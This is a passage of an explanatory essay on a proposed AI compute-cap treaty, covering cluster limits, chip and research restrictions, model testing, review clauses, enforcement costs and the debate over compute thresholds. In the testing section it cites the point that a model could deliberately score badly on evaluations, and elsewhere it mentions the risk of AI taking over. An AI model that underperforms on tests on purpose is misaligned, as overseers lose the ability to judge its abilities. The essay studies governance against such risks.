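Governments could also lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues think their limit might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Halving it would offset only nine months of progress in methods at the central rate and would make inspectors' work harder. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

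Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training, but warns that competent evaders might disguise it. Such monitoring would address volunteer networks, which have to send data between homes, but not 500 cards in one warehouse.

### Limiting production and links

MIRI's draft would let the treaty's governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This is mainly meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. The draft would also ban research on faster or more efficient AI chips. Its definition of an AI chip can include other hardware that works well for AI, so the parties could extend both rules to gaming cards.

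Even if consumer chips stopped improving, the group would lose only a year and a half, because better methods would keep reducing the computation it needs. Limiting only AI chips could backfire. If factories switched to making gaming cards and the cards' price-performance grew by 50% a year, the group would cross the threshold after 4.7 years.

A limit on consumer chips would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI training, including gamers, film studios and scientists. The chip industry would have strong reasons to oppose it. Scher and colleagues count nearly 900,000 employees at the main companies that design and make advanced chips or the equipment used to make them.

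A narrower rule would leave the cards' speed alone but prevent fast connections between them. Nvidia has removed the dedicated link from its top gaming cards, starting with the RTX 4090, though owners can still connect cards through a motherboard or a network. If the group's cards could exchange data only at the speed of a good home connection, the losses estimated earlier for volunteer networks suggest the group would keep about 30% of its compute. That would delay the group by a year, or less if low-communication training improves.

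Limits built into consumer chips have a poor record. In 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming cards that mined Ethereum at half speed, to discourage miners from buying them. Miners had fully bypassed the limit by mid-2022.

### Restricting research on training methods

Slowing progress in methods to 1.5-fold a year would delay the group more than any other measure in the table. Even slowing it to twofold a year would postpone the crossing to six and a half years.

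Besides research on AI chips and how to make them, Scher and colleagues would restrict two kinds of research on methods:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- training spread across unmonitored sites

An international office would decide which of these projects to prohibit and which could continue under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so using an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

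These rules are meant to prevent sudden advances as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would bring the group's crossing date forward by 20 months, perhaps with no warning.

The historical evidence on whether such restrictions work is mixed. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. But the US government also classified encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996, and the program PGP still spread around the world after its release in 1991.

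AI research is more like encryption than like nuclear weapons, because people can do much of it on ordinary computers and the main methods are already public. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025. Slowing progress to twofold a year therefore seems more achievable than slowing it to 1.5-fold.

A low cap is a weak substitute for such restrictions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that doubling a cap would barely change how many past innovations researchers could have developed under it.

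Research restrictions also make other measures more effective, because a gap takes longer to close when growth is slow. If methods improved by only 1.5-fold a year and consumer chips did not improve at all, a tenfold cut in the number of cards a group can gather would delay the crossing by almost six years instead of two. Slowing methods and halting improvement in consumer chips would together delay the crossing by ten years, to about 15 years, whereas the delays from each measure alone add up to only five and a half years.

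### Testing models and reviewing the limits

Under MIRI's draft, officials could test any model trained with the treaty's approval and could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. The results would show how capable a model developers can now train with a given amount of computation, and so whether the limits should be lowered. Tests would not delay a group training in secret, because it would not submit its model.

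Tests could not replace a cap either. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler write that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and that a developer or a model could score badly on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that no set of tests covers every possible risk. Testers also need a model to test, so a dangerous model might exist before anyone found out.

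A review clause lets the parties reset the limits, and the time between reviews determines how outdated a limit can become. MIRI's draft calls for a conference every three years. In that time, methods would improve 16-fold at the central rate and more than 200-fold at the high rate. Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

In urgent cases, the draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The 30-day period is short enough because methods would improve by only about 8% in that time.

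The veto is a bigger problem. If the two countries disagree, the existing cap stays in force. That protects it from the kind of commercial pressure that raised American export limits almost a thousandfold, but it also lets either country block a reduction while methods keep improving. If the treaty included a schedule of reductions, the cap would keep falling unless both countries agreed to stop it.

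The European Union gives officials more freedom. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends giving similar powers to any regulator that uses compute thresholds. A treaty body with such powers could react faster, but governments might hesitate to give it control over such a valuable industry.

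### The enforcement dilemma

A fixed registration limit covers smaller and smaller owners over time, because fewer machines are needed for the same computing power. Measured by speed alone, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents now equals about 75 RTX 5090s. The table shows how many top gaming cards would reach the limit in later years if each year's card were 30% faster than the last at the same price. The last column assumes that governments also cut the limit by a factor of 2.5 each year to keep up with better methods.

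| Years after the treaty starts | Cards that reach a fixed limit | Cards that reach a falling limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 58 | 23 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 |
| 3 | 34 | 2 |
| 4 | 26 | less than 1 |
| 10 | 5 | |
| 16 | 1 | |

At today's list price, 75 cards cost $150,000, so the limit affects companies and universities but very few individuals. After ten years, a fixed limit would apply to a hobbyist with five cards, and after 16 years to a household with one good gaming PC. A falling limit would reach small firms within a year or two and households in the fourth year.

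Inspectors would have far more places to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors just over 700 facilities. If top graphics cards make up 3% of shipments, as assumed earlier, people buy about 1.4 million of them a year.

Governments could spare small owners by raising the limit as chips improve. But if the limit stayed at 75 top cards, an unmonitored cluster would be 3.7 times as fast after five years, and with better methods it would have about 360 times as much effective compute. Heim and Koessler describe a similar dilemma for ordinary regulation. Better methods are a reason both to lower a threshold, because smaller runs become more dangerous, and to raise it, because more small developers can reach it.

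### Privacy, cost and scientific freedom

MIRI also opposes monitoring home computers, which is one of its main reasons for wanting to restrict research. If methods stop improving, the limit on clusters can stay where it is, and inspectors can leave households alone for longer. In effect, MIRI would rather supervise thousands of researchers than millions of computer owners. But restricting research only postpones the problem, because home computers would still exceed a fixed limit as chips improved, unless the treaty also slowed improvements in consumer hardware.

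Critics also worry that a government could use the treaty's powers to track researchers and control computing for its own ends. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think an unrestricted race is worse, because it could give unrivalled power to whoever controls the first superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. These would be weakest in countries that already spy on their citizens, and those countries would run much of the enforcement within their own borders.

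Besides reducing chip sales, the draft would delay whatever benefits stronger AI might bring, including in medicine. To limit this loss, it would keep existing models available and allow exemptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

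Research restrictions raise a free speech question that American courts have not settled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions would cover only a small part of science. But that part would be hard to separate from the rest, because a method for training a medical model with less computing power may also work for a general-purpose one.

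### The dispute over compute as a measure

All these responses assume that the size of a training run is a reasonable guide to its danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number. None of the policies that used thresholds explained why they had chosen 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Better data and later fine-tuning can also make a small model outperform a much larger one. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

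The example is less striking when measured in FLOP. Llama 3 8B was trained on about four times as much text as Falcon, so its training took roughly a fifth as much computation. Still, Meta released it only seven months after Falcon, which supports Hooker's point that the relationship can shift quickly.

Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's criticism overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They defend compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more of it are more capable on average. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards a model needs.

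This defence supports a treaty's monitoring threshold better than its cap. Heim and Koessler think compute alone should generally not determine the final safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but a cap uses compute to make that decision. Scher and colleagues use compute as an imperfect proxy anyway, because they think a single mistake could be fatal.

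Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Such a threshold can work as a filter but not as a cap, because the largest legal models under a cap are only as large as it allows, and a limit based on them would mostly depend on its own previous level.

The more recent *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds to the doubts by pointing out that a model trained below a threshold can match one above it if its user lets it do much more computation on each question. The same model could then be safe or dangerous depending on how someone runs it. This has limits, because a model like GPT-4 might not be able to use most of the extra computation if it were given 100,000 times as much.

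*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For an open model such as gpt-oss-120B, 1% would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit on post-training, so the limit would stop major retraining of such models but not ordinary fine-tuning.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds encourage developers to find ways to use less computation. A cap would strengthen that incentive, since companies would have no other legal way to build better models from scratch.

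*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate risks well themselves. It finds the case for such thresholds strongest when they trigger mild rules, such as requiring developers to register large models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best, and gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that can go wrong.

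*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus, but treaty drafters still base limits on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and all four that name specific limits cap the FLOP used for training.

The criticisms apply more strongly to a high cap that stays fixed for years than to a low one with a wide safety margin. If ability can jump by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computation, a cap just below the danger level is useless, but one a thousand times below it still leaves room for error.

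### What the time is for

A temporary cap can be worthwhile if it lasts long enough for people to do something useful with the time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply this reasoning to a related measure, a limit on the share of computing power that AI companies use to develop more capable AI. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system.

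A cap could also allow time to improve enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, and think adding them to existing chips could take another one or two. By those estimates, the work would take three to seven years, and the $1 million group would cross in the middle of that range. The controls would reduce the danger from hidden data centres, but would not affect gaming cards unless manufacturers built them into those too.

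Safety research could take much longer. Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe might take at least 30 years. If hardware improved at the central rate for that long, less than $400 worth of gaming cards could reach MIRI's cap in a year. Even at 15% a year, the cost would fall to about $15,000. A cap meant to last for decades would therefore need to slow improvements in consumer hardware as well as research, or depend on people not wanting to break it.

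Deciding when the cap is no longer needed is harder. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control, and experts would have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further.

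Most of these conditions depend on judgement, and people who disagree about the danger today would probably disagree about whether the world had met them. Some critics argue that researchers cannot learn to control stronger systems without building them. If so, a cap might prevent the research that would justify lifting it. Researchers still have plenty to study in existing models, but controlling those would be uncertain evidence that they could control much more capable ones.

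Scher and colleagues answer that uncertainty about how hard the problem is gives governments a reason to prepare for a long halt, which they could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their draft treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a relaxation of its limits. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters before leaving.
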